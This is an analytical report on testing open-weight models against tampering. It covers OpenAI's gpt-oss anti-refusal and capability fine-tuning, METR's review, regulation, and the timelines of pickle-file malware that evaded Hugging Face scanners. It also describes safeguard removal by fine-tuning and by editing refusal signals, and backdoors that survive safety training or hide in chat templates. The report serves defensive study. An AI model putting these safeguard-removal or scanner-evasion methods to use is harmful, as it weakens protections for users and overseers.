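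The team assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The team used OpenAI's own training system, which few attackers could match. It tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released models.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The team left out self-improvement because it thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and would remain so after a little more training. For the other two, it wanted to know whether an altered gpt-oss would reach the framework's "High" level. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

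The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### What the altered model could do

In biology, the altered gpt-oss was usually a little worse than o3 and level with or slightly ahead of the open-weight models:

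| Benchmark | What it tests | Expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
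| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Not stated | Worse | Clearly better |

Retraining mattered most where the original model had refused to answer. The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused the questions, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts. The retrained version was still well short of experts at finding errors in procedures, even after the team created extra training material for this weakness.

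SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browser. Removing refusals is the cheap part of the attack, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars might get much of the same benefit.

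The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven, because the team did not retrain them. A fair measure of what a release adds would be:

Added capability = score of the altered new model − score of the best existing open-weight model after the same alteration

OpenAI used unaltered models to measure what attackers could already do, so it probably underestimated that and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. This makes its conclusion about gpt-oss more cautious, but the other models' scores are a poor guide to how dangerous those models are.

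For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text, and then tested it on professional-level challenges kept out of the training. The model did slightly better than before, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it still did worse than o3. The team also tested models on five simulated computer networks, and no model got through any of them without hints.

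Removing refusals could not help here, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The browser did not help much either. The model did not use it in 74 per cent of attempts and found useful information with it in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

Repeated attempts might make up for some of this. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them at least once. An attacker looking for flaws in open-source code could tolerate that many failures, but they would probably expose an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

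These cybersecurity results quickly became outdated. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. A developer repeating OpenAI's test today could not assume that its model would fail for lack of general skill.

### An outside review, but no public pass mark

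OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) connects these results to the release. OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could raise the model to High, and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

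Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to look for weaknesses in the test. One was METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR examined the method, an early draft of the paper, and records of the same attack on another OpenAI model. It did not retrain gpt-oss or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account. METR says that this approval did not change its conclusions, although a reference to the confidential draft was removed.

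METR made 17 recommendations and considered six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. Some of these changed the test substantially. For example, METR focused on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, and a model that beat them there too would have looked much closer to High. OpenAI responded by training gpt-oss on laboratory procedures with deliberate errors, so that the test would not understate what an attacker could achieve. It also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' abilities.

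The main disagreement was about the threshold for rating a model High. METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore have to trust that OpenAI did not adjust the thresholds after seeing the scores. METR suggests that developers could at least show their thresholds to external reviewers before testing begins.

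Even a clear threshold would not have made the decision automatic. OpenAI's framework allows for "holistic judgment" alongside test results, and Wallace and colleagues say only that their findings contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI has not published a rule under which a particular score would have stopped the release of gpt-oss. However, Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for additional safety tests.

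Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have since appeared, according to Transformer. OpenAI had expected attackers to remove the refusals and released the model because it thought such versions would not be much more dangerous than what was already available. Its test is therefore not evidence that the safeguards are hard to remove.

METR also notes a gap in the kinds of attacker that OpenAI considered. A well-funded biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the improved weights. Others could then misuse a model that they could not have afforded to make. METR's review did not cover this possibility.

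### Have later releases repeated the test?

Thinking Machines based part of its release process on OpenAI's. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company describes training versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then testing their knowledge and skills in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The altered models gave no more help in these areas than existing open-weight models did.

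As Thinking Machines describes it, this test was less demanding than OpenAI's. The company removed the models' refusals but does not mention separately trying to make them better at biology or hacking. It also gives its conclusions without scores, so readers cannot tell how close the altered models came to the best existing ones.

The company also gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI to test for weapons and cybersecurity risks and Apollo Research to test for deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. They found either no meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models or that Inkling's safeguards were not meaningfully weaker. The article does not say whether any of them altered the weights.

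Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model had extra safety training because open weights raise their own concerns, and that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta describes its release requirement more definitely than OpenAI or Thinking Machines does, but the announcement does not say whether Meta tested the model against those thresholds before or after an attempt to remove the extra training.

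| Release | Tampering test | Result | Could a failure have stopped the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Anti-refusal training, then capability training in biology and cybersecurity | Below High in both areas | It would have counted against release, but OpenAI published no pass mark |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small, 2026 | Anti-refusal training | No new help with weapons or cyber tasks | The test informed the decision, but the company had yet to publish conditions for stopping |
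| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Not mentioned in the announcement | Meta says the model met its release thresholds | Meta required the model to meet the thresholds, but does not say whether they cover altered versions |

A developer that publishes no result may still have run the test and kept its methods private to avoid helping attackers. Even developers that report a test may withhold much of the detail. OpenAI, for example, described its attack only in outline and did not release the altered weights. Meta's announcement refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a fuller evaluation report. But people could download the weights before that report appeared, so any fault outsiders find in it will come too late to affect the release.

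Meta's earlier *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the closed version of the model. It finds the remaining risks acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's own service. Meta can block users of that service or change the model, but it can't do either with downloaded copies, so an open release needs its own assessment.

Developers must also decide whether to test again when they publish a modified version of an open-weight model. OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, which TechInformed describes as two models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify text according to a safety policy. A lighter test is arguably reasonable here because attackers already had the original weights and OpenAI had tried to make them dangerous in its own tests. The argument is weaker if fine-tuning added a capability that attackers could not easily have added themselves.

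Open-weight releases are now so frequent that testing practice matters for many companies. In October 2026 alone, Brand and Lambert picked out new models from DeepSeek, NVIDIA, Xiaomi and Reflection (*Latest open artifacts (#25)*, 2026). In November, Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily Online describes as the largest open model in the world (*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026). Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

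*Beyond the Binary* found no widely adopted rules for releasing open weights, and large differences in safety practice between companies and between countries. A developer that runs a demanding tampering test may therefore be competing with one that has run none.

### When comparison with other models stops being reassuring

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on the argument that their models would add little to what was already available. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can download an equally capable one elsewhere.

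It works less well as a permanent rule. Suppose a model scoring 80 on some test would be dangerous, the best open-weight model scores 60, and each developer accepts an increase of up to five points. Four releases could then take open-weight models from 60 to 80, although each developer's own contribution was small. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

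A purely relative rule also lets the least careful developer set the standard. Once one company has published a dangerous model, others can cite it to justify releasing similar ones.

Open-weight models are now close behind closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months later. Amazon (2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 per cent on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, against 71.2 per cent for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra. On a test of scientific work, though, Kimi scores only 35.7 per cent, against 67.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither test measures dangerous capability, but the results make it harder to assume that an open-weight model is safe simply because it is behind the closed ones.

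Once an altered model would be dangerous in absolute terms, its developer can no longer rely on OpenAI's argument and would have to make the safeguards much harder to remove, keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, or withhold the weights.

The evidence on keeping hazardous knowledge out of training data is mixed. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It compared the model with o4-mini, which did not have the same reduction. After anti-refusal training, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had no obvious protective effect.

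Removing whole documents may work better than using fewer of them. Thinking Machines cites research in which developers filtered documents related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. The models did worse on tests of harmful capability but kept their other abilities. The company thinks filtering is most promising for biology, where much of the knowledge consists of particular experimental findings. It regards whether a very capable model could still work out what its developer had removed as an open question.

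### What would make a developer test again?

Researchers had shown for years that fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals, and OpenAI used that idea to test gpt-oss before release. Thinking Machines then credited OpenAI's approach and adapted it. But a test before one release becomes a standing evaluation only if the developer repeats it on later models or when attacks improve.

A new way of removing refusals would do little to make the gpt-oss results out of date, because anti-refusal training had already brought refusals close to zero. A technique that made the model more capable would matter much more. Wallace and colleagues name several possibilities that they did not fully explore, including better software for dividing work between AI agents, specialist security tools, and further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

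After releasing a model, a developer can still use a new result to warn others, change its plans for the next model, or revise its estimate of what attackers can do. Repeating old tests is most useful to developers that publish a series of related models, because an attack that works on one may also work on the next.

Developers can set such rules in their current safety frameworks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta's October announcement refers to a newer framework with a different name. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card states that an assessment of open weights should cover a reasonable range of feasible modifications, including fine-tuning. This principle does not require OpenAI to repeat the assessment whenever a new technique appears.

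Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to a more open stage of release, or what change in capability should halt the process. It plans to publish a fuller framework with conditions for access and for stopping. For now, the company has run the Inkling test but has not publicly committed to how it will treat a failure.

Tampering also matters for models whose developers don't plan to publish the weights. Someone who steals the weights can remove refusals as easily as someone who downloads an open-weight model. A developer that relies mainly on refusals therefore needs strong security, and would benefit from knowing how dangerous the model would be without refusals. OpenAI could already measure this for at least one closed model, since it used a non-refusing version of o3 as a comparison for gpt-oss.

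### Models that customers fine-tune

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. Customers send instructions and training data to the company's computers, where the altered model stays. Customers can weaken the model's safeguards this way, on purpose or by accident. TamperBench's experiments showed that even training on harmless data can weaken them.

Thinking Machines offers such a service, called Tinker. Customers can supply their own data and control much of the training process. The company says a provider of this kind of service can monitor its use, maintain safeguards around the model and withdraw a customer's access. It accepts that fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than ordinary access to a model, but considers the risk lower than that of publishing the weights.

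These are mostly controls on the customer, and the article does not describe a fixed test that every fine-tuned model has to pass. Monitoring can catch misuse that a short test would miss, but it may do so only after the harm has begun. A provider could test each fine-tuned model before the customer uses it and then monitor it for problems.

Hosted fine-tuning is also where repeated tests would be most useful. If researchers publish a new attack, the provider can test the customised models it still holds and suspend those that fail. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for copies on other people's computers.

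Thinking Machines also sees hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary access and open weights. A developer could first let selected outside researchers tamper with a model, learn what they can make it do, and publish the weights only if the results are acceptable. This limited access would have to last long enough for real testing, but not so long that defenders are studying an outdated model.

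### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act exempts many open-source models from some of its paperwork, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the systemic risks. A developer could do some adversarial testing with hostile prompts alone, so Article 55 leaves it unclear whether the developer must also alter the weights.

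The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test a model with methods that match what realistic attackers could do. For an open-weight model, that should include fine-tuning. They also agree to update their reports on a model if better evaluation methods emerge or new developments undermine the earlier results. This comes close to a duty to respond to new attacks, although signatories still have to judge whether a change is important enough to require an update. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act.

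California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The framework has to explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes. The law does not require a tampering test, but a company that promised one in its framework could be penalised for skipping it, which gives developers some reason to keep their promises vague.

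The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, focuses on who does the checking. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know exactly what to check. An auditor could ask for the results of tampering tests, but would have little to inspect if the company had not run any.

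Several of the six companies publish open weights, but the accord does not include Amazon, Thinking Machines, Reflection, Mistral or any Chinese developer. It therefore leaves out the makers of many of the strongest open-weight models.

Other recent government action concerns who may distribute or buy these models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Brand and Lambert describe an October order from the US Department of Homeland Security that restricts the use of DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement. It is unclear whether the order also covers models that other companies fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on their output.

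In the same month, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed that developers obtain approval before sharing frontier AI models internationally. Open-source technology would receive approval automatically, so the proposal would not currently require Chinese developers to test open-weight models before release. Brand and Lambert note that officials could later use the same system for stricter controls.

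### Could governments or hosting companies run the tests?

Government institutes could test altered models without the commercial pressure that developers face. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends that auditors of open-weight models receive full access and include hostile fine-tuning in their tests of worst-case capability.

Any competent tester can get this access once a developer publishes the weights, but an institute would need it earlier to influence the release decision. It would also need time, specialist data and a lot of computing power to match OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. A test that only removed refusals would take fewer resources and could still show what an ordinary attacker would gain, as Thinking Machines' test did.

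The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that legal obligations should also extend to inference providers, the companies that run models for paying customers. Seven of them offered Meta's Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. These companies can refuse to run a version whose safeguards someone has removed, which would make it harder for people without powerful computers to use. They cannot stop people who have enough hardware of their own, and Meta says two high-end Apple desktop computers can run the whole of Muse Spark Open.

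## How quickly do defences follow a new technique?

Scanner makers often fix a flaw before the public learns of it, because the people who find it usually report it privately first. Tests for attacks on the weights have mostly taken much longer to appear, and no hub is known to run them routinely. Scanners also still miss some attacks on files long after they are published. In March 2026, someone uploaded malware to Hugging Face that relied on a loading path researchers had described about seven months earlier, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it.

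### Nine techniques and their dates

The first six techniques below concern model files and the last three concern weights. The tool listed for each is the earliest with a known date, so an older one may exist.

| Technique | First public description | First report to a defender | First tool that covers it | First routine use by a hub or developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged pickle files | 6 February 2025 | 20 January 2025 | Hugging Face's PickleScan, by 6 February 2025 | Hugging Face, by 6 February 2025 |
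| An unusual compression format | 6 February 2025 | 20 January 2025 | PickleScan 0.0.20, 12 February 2025 | Date unknown |
| Archives that crash PickleScan | 10 March 2025 | Before 9 March 2025 | PickleScan 0.0.23, 9 March 2025 | Date unknown |
| A parsing error in PickleScan | 12 August 2025 | Before 10 August 2025 | PickleScan 0.0.27, 10 August 2025 | Date unknown |
| Three further PickleScan flaws | 10 September 2025 | 29 June 2025 | PickleScan 0.0.31, 8 September 2025 | Date unknown |
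| PyTorch's old archive format | August 2025 | Unknown | ModelShield, about 30 March 2026 | None known |
| Safeguard removal by fine-tuning | 2023 | Unknown | Safety Gap Toolkit, July 2025 | None known, though OpenAI tested gpt-oss before its August 2025 release |
| Removal of refusal through internal signals | 2024 | Unknown | Safety Gap Toolkit, July 2025 | None known |
| Backdoors that survive safety training | January 2024 | Unknown | Detectors in TrojAI's April 2024 round | None known |

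PickleScan's release dates come from piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, but it is unclear when it installed each version.

### Why a slow repair can still come before publication

Coverage lag starts when a technique is published. It is easy to confuse with report-to-fix time, which runs from the first private report to the fix.

Researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, so a flaw can take months to repair and still have a negative coverage lag. The last column below measures the lag only up to the first tool, because the dates of routine use are mostly unknown. The true coverage lag is at least as long as the lag shown, since a tool offers no protection until someone runs it.

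| Technique | Report to fix | Publication to first tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Damaged pickle files | 17 days at most | 0 days at most |
| An unusual compression format | 23 days | 6 days |
| Archives that crash PickleScan | Unknown | −1 day |
| A parsing error in PickleScan | Unknown | −2 days |
| Three further PickleScan flaws | 71 days | −2 days |
| PyTorch's old archive format | Unknown | About 7 months |
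| Safeguard removal by fine-tuning | Not applicable | 18 to 30 months |
| Removal of refusal through internal signals | Not applicable | 6 to 18 months |
| Backdoors that survive safety training | Not applicable | 3 months |

The three further flaws show how much the measured response time depends on the choice of dates. JFrog reported them to PickleScan's maintainer on 29 June 2025, according to its *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). One made the scanner trust a file's extension over its contents. Another made it stop scanning an archive with an incorrect checksum, although PyTorch would still load the file. The third made it label some dangerous functions "suspicious" instead of "dangerous", because it checked only for exact module names.

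JFrog dates PickleScan's fix to 2 September, 65 days after it reported the flaws. The fix reached users in version 0.0.31 on 8 September, 71 days after the report. That was almost three months before JFrog published its article on 2 December, but only two days before GitLab's *CVE-2025-10157* (2025) described one of the flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, described another a week later.

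PickleScan's users therefore had two days, not three months, to upgrade before the first flaw became public. Anyone who waited for JFrog's article before upgrading used a scanner with publicly listed weaknesses for most of the autumn.

The repairs may have taken 71 days because the maintainer was busy, not because they were difficult. PickleScan had no releases between 7 April and 10 August 2025. Four versions released in August still had the flaws, and version 0.0.31 then fixed them.

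### The damaged pickle files of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models to Hugging Face. Each contained a reverse shell for controlling the victim's computer, and Hugging Face's scanners had not marked either model as unsafe.

The models used a different compression format from PyTorch's usual one, and the pickle instructions inside were damaged partway through. PickleScan checked that a pickle file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so the damage stopped the scan. Python's loader doesn't check the file first. It runs the instructions in order, and the attacker had put the harmful ones at the beginning, so they would run before the loader reached the damage.

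ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless test. PickleScan warned about an intact file but reported only an error for a damaged copy, although the code in both files ran.

Hugging Face removed the two models in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in damaged files. ReversingLabs (2025) announced the discovery on 6 February, and its research article already mentions this change, so the change probably took no more than 17 days. Support for the other compression format came in version 0.0.20, released six days after the announcement, according to release notes collected by Safety CLI, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages.

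The six-day gap was probably not very dangerous. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the unusual format either, so a victim would have had to unpack the model some other way. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an active attack.

Similar flaws kept appearing, in which an error ended the scan but did not stop the model from loading. In March 2025, PickleScan fixed two ways of altering an archive so that the scanner crashed while PyTorch still loaded the model. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes both among four flaws that the security company had reported privately, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-1944* (2025) shows that one of the two became public the day after the fix. The parsing error that PickleScan fixed in August and the checksum flaw it fixed in September worked in much the same way.

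JFrog recommends that organisations follow a broader rule and remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. This would have stopped all of these files without anyone knowing the technique. A large hub would find the rule harder to adopt, because scanners also fail on harmless files. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files without a valid scan result in popular repositories, and none of them was malicious.

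### The reverse shell of March 2026

On 27 March 2026, someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face and presented it as a version of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes, but a real version would have needed about 300 megabytes of weights. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* reports that it contained a single harmful call, which opened a reverse shell when someone loaded the file.

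The attacker used an undisguised call to one of the best-known dangerous functions, which all the common scanners recognise in an ordinary pickle file. But the attacker had packed the call in an old archive format that PyTorch could still open, and none of Hugging Face's scanners detected it there.

This format was one of the 22 loading paths in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, the paper on PickleCloak, which first appeared as a preprint in August 2025, about seven months before the upload. The conference version came out later in 2026, so dating the technique from that version would make the attack wrongly appear to precede the paper.

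PickleScan 1.0.4, released on 2 March 2026, was the fourteenth version since the one PickleCloak's developers had tested, but it still missed the old archive format when ModelShield's developers tried it. The number of updates to a scanner is therefore a poor guide to whether it covers a particular attack. ModelAudit, which Hugging Face does not use, recognised the format in the same tests.

It is less clear why Protect AI's scanner missed the file. The final version of *The Art of Hide and Seek* says Protect AI resolved all the reports it received from the researchers and updated the scanner it runs on Hugging Face. Its examples are archives inside other archives, compressed Joblib files and unlisted functions. The researchers may not have reported the old PyTorch format to Protect AI, or the update may have been incomplete.

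ModelShield found the malware three days after the upload. It loads each model and monitors its behaviour, so it did not need a rule for the archive format. It detected the model starting a command shell and contacting an outside server. Hugging Face removed the model within two days. Amazon, whose cloud service hosted the attacker's server, also took action after the researchers reported it.

The model had 108 downloads by the time ModelShield flagged it. The number of victims is unknown and could be much lower, because automated programs also download new models. ModelShield later caught another malicious model within an hour of its upload, and it already had 126 downloads. People who loaded the March file may also have had some protection, because PyTorch's restricted loader, which blocks the PickleCloak attacks, has been on by default since version 2.6. ModelShield's developers tested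 with versions 1.13 and 2.4, which predate that default.

ModelShield's developers believe this was the first documented use of the format in a real attack. The attacker may have learned of the format from the PickleCloak paper, but there is no evidence of this, and the format had long been part of PyTorch.

After their first study, ModelShield's developers kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August 2026. They checked another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including two pieces of real malware. ModelShield caught one of these within an hour and the other within three hours. Monitoring behaviour can therefore greatly shorten the delay in defending against a new loading path. But with 126 downloads in the first hour, a hub would probably also need to finish scanning a file before letting anyone download it.

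### Checks for altered weights

Researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards. In 2024, others showed that editing an internal signal linked to refusal could do the same without further training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published by FAR.AI in July 2025, combined both methods in one package that developers could run on different models. Before and after an attack, the toolkit measures how often a model complies with dangerous requests, how much hazardous knowledge it has, and how good its ordinary answers are.

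That date is a rough marker, because reusable code can exist before anyone presents it as a tool. The 2024 paper on refusal came with code for its own method, so the delay was zero if that code counts. Qi and colleagues had also published code for testing a model before and after an attack, but FAR.AI's researchers describe it as closely tied to one study and hard to extend. An early version of TamperBench, called SafeTuneBed, appeared at a workshop before Hossain and colleagues published the full benchmark in February 2026.

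A benchmark that adds one technique may not cover the next. TamperBench's main results do not include the attack that removes a model's refusals by editing its weights without training, although researchers had published that method two years earlier.

Routine use has taken even longer. In July 2025, FAR.AI's researchers reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had disclosed about their open-weight models and found no sign that any of them had tested a model with its safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not publish its methods or results. OpenAI tested an altered version of gpt-oss a month later, and Thinking Machines adapted the approach in 2026, but neither company has published a schedule for repeating the test.

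Backdoors seem to have been covered much faster. In January 2024, Anthropic showed that a backdoor in a language model could survive several kinds of safety training. TrojAI held its first large language model round that April.

Three months overstates how quickly defences follow, however. IARPA had announced TrojAI in February 2019, so by 2024 the programme already had funding, test computers and a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that Meta's release of the LLaMA models in February 2023 allowed the programme to begin working on large language models. Measured from that release, the first round on such models took 14 months.

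The April round also addressed a different question from Anthropic's finding, which was about whether safety training removes backdoors. According to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), the detectors in the round had to tell six backdoored versions of Llama 2 from six clean ones.

If any test for planted triggers counts, coverage began before Anthropic's paper. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, in which entrants received a list of harmful outputs and had to find the triggers that produced them. Entrants found it much easier to make the model produce a harmful output than to recover the planted trigger. A detector can therefore reveal harmful behaviour without showing that anyone planted it.

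By the time Microsoft published its backdoor scanner, 25 months after Anthropic's paper, TrojAI had ended.

### Three techniques with unclear coverage

Researchers have published other attacks that do not fit neatly into the checks described so far:

- A model can behave normally until someone compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, and only then show the planted behaviour.
- An attacker can put a backdoor in the chat template, a piece of text supplied with the model that sets out how to arrange a conversation before the model reads it.
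- Faults in a computer's memory can change a model's weights after the file has loaded.

It is unclear whether any hub or developer regularly checks for these. None is among the nine attacks in TamperBench's main results, but a more specialised test may exist.

Each would need a check at a different point. A tester would have to repeat the safety tests on the compressed versions people use to catch the first. A hub could look for the second by comparing a copied model's template with the original developer's and flagging differences. A hub can do little about the third, because the file may be clean when the user downloads it. Whoever runs the model would have to check the weights in memory or use hardware that detects such faults.

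### Why some checks arrive sooner

The amount of computing required explains part of the difference. In ModelShield's tests, PickleScan took a median of 0.07 seconds to check a model, so a hub can apply a new rule to every upload. TamperBench, by contrast, makes 40 attempts for each pairing of a model with a training attack. Model size is another limit. In July 2025, the Safety Gap Toolkit could fine-tune models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight powerful processors. Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion, would have been too large for that setup.

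But computing requirements cannot be the whole explanation. Removing refusal through a model's internal signals needs no training and much less computing power than fine-tuning. Yet the same toolkit introduced tests for both, and nobody appears to run either test routinely.

Scanner makers also have a clearer task than model developers. PickleScan's maintainer can use a single sample file to check whether a repair worked. A developer whose model fails a tampering test has no comparable repair, because the known defences either fail under strong attacks or badly damage the model. A company has less reason to pay for a test if it does not know what it would do about a failure.

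How quickly a flaw is fixed seems to depend less on public identifiers than one might expect. PickleScan fixed the parsing error on 10 August 2025, and GitLab listed the flaw two days later. According to OSV, the flaw received a CVE number only on 17 June 2026, ten months after the fix. VulnCheck, which assigned the number, credits the discovery to the account that hosts PickleCloak's code, so it almost certainly came from that project.

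Identifiers are more useful for alerting users that they need to upgrade and for establishing dates. Without the September entries for the flaws JFrog reported, its December article would look like their first publication. Techniques for removing safeguards usually have no such record, which is one reason their dates are approximate.

Ownership probably makes the biggest difference to how quickly defences follow. PickleScan has a maintainer who can change it, and Hugging Face has a security team that can remove a model within a day. Responsibility for the old PyTorch format was more divided. PyTorch's developers could have dropped support for it, each scanner's maker could have learned to read it, and Hugging Face could have blocked files it could not scan. Any one of these steps might have stopped the March attack, but each party could reasonably leave the problem to another.

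No one has a comparable duty to test every open-weight model for tampering. The developer controls the release, independent researchers maintain the benchmarks, and the hub distributes the model. With a clear owner, TrojAI produced new test sets about every two months for more than four years. Such a check depends on its funding, though, and TrojAI's supply of new attacks stopped when the programme ended.

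### What the dates leave out

These nine techniques are not a random sample. Five of the six file attacks concern PickleScan, whose code, releases and known flaws are public. Protect AI can add a rule to its commercial scanner without publishing the date, so its response times are harder to measure. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* names Wiz and Checkmarx among the other companies that have found ways to abuse pickle files, and defences may have followed some of those discoveries much faster or slower.

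The available cases probably make scanner makers look faster than they are. Security companies like to write about flaws they helped to fix, and researchers often delay publication until a repair is ready. A private report that a maintainer ignores may never become public. The two-day and one-day leads in the table are therefore weak evidence of how long a typical report waits.

For attacks on the weights, secrecy may make defences look slower than they were. A developer could have tested its models against fine-tuning in 2023 and kept the results private for security or commercial reasons. Meta's undisclosed risk assessments might have included such a test, although FAR.AI's researchers thought they did not. Outsiders can date only what developers publish, so some of the long delays may be delays in disclosure.
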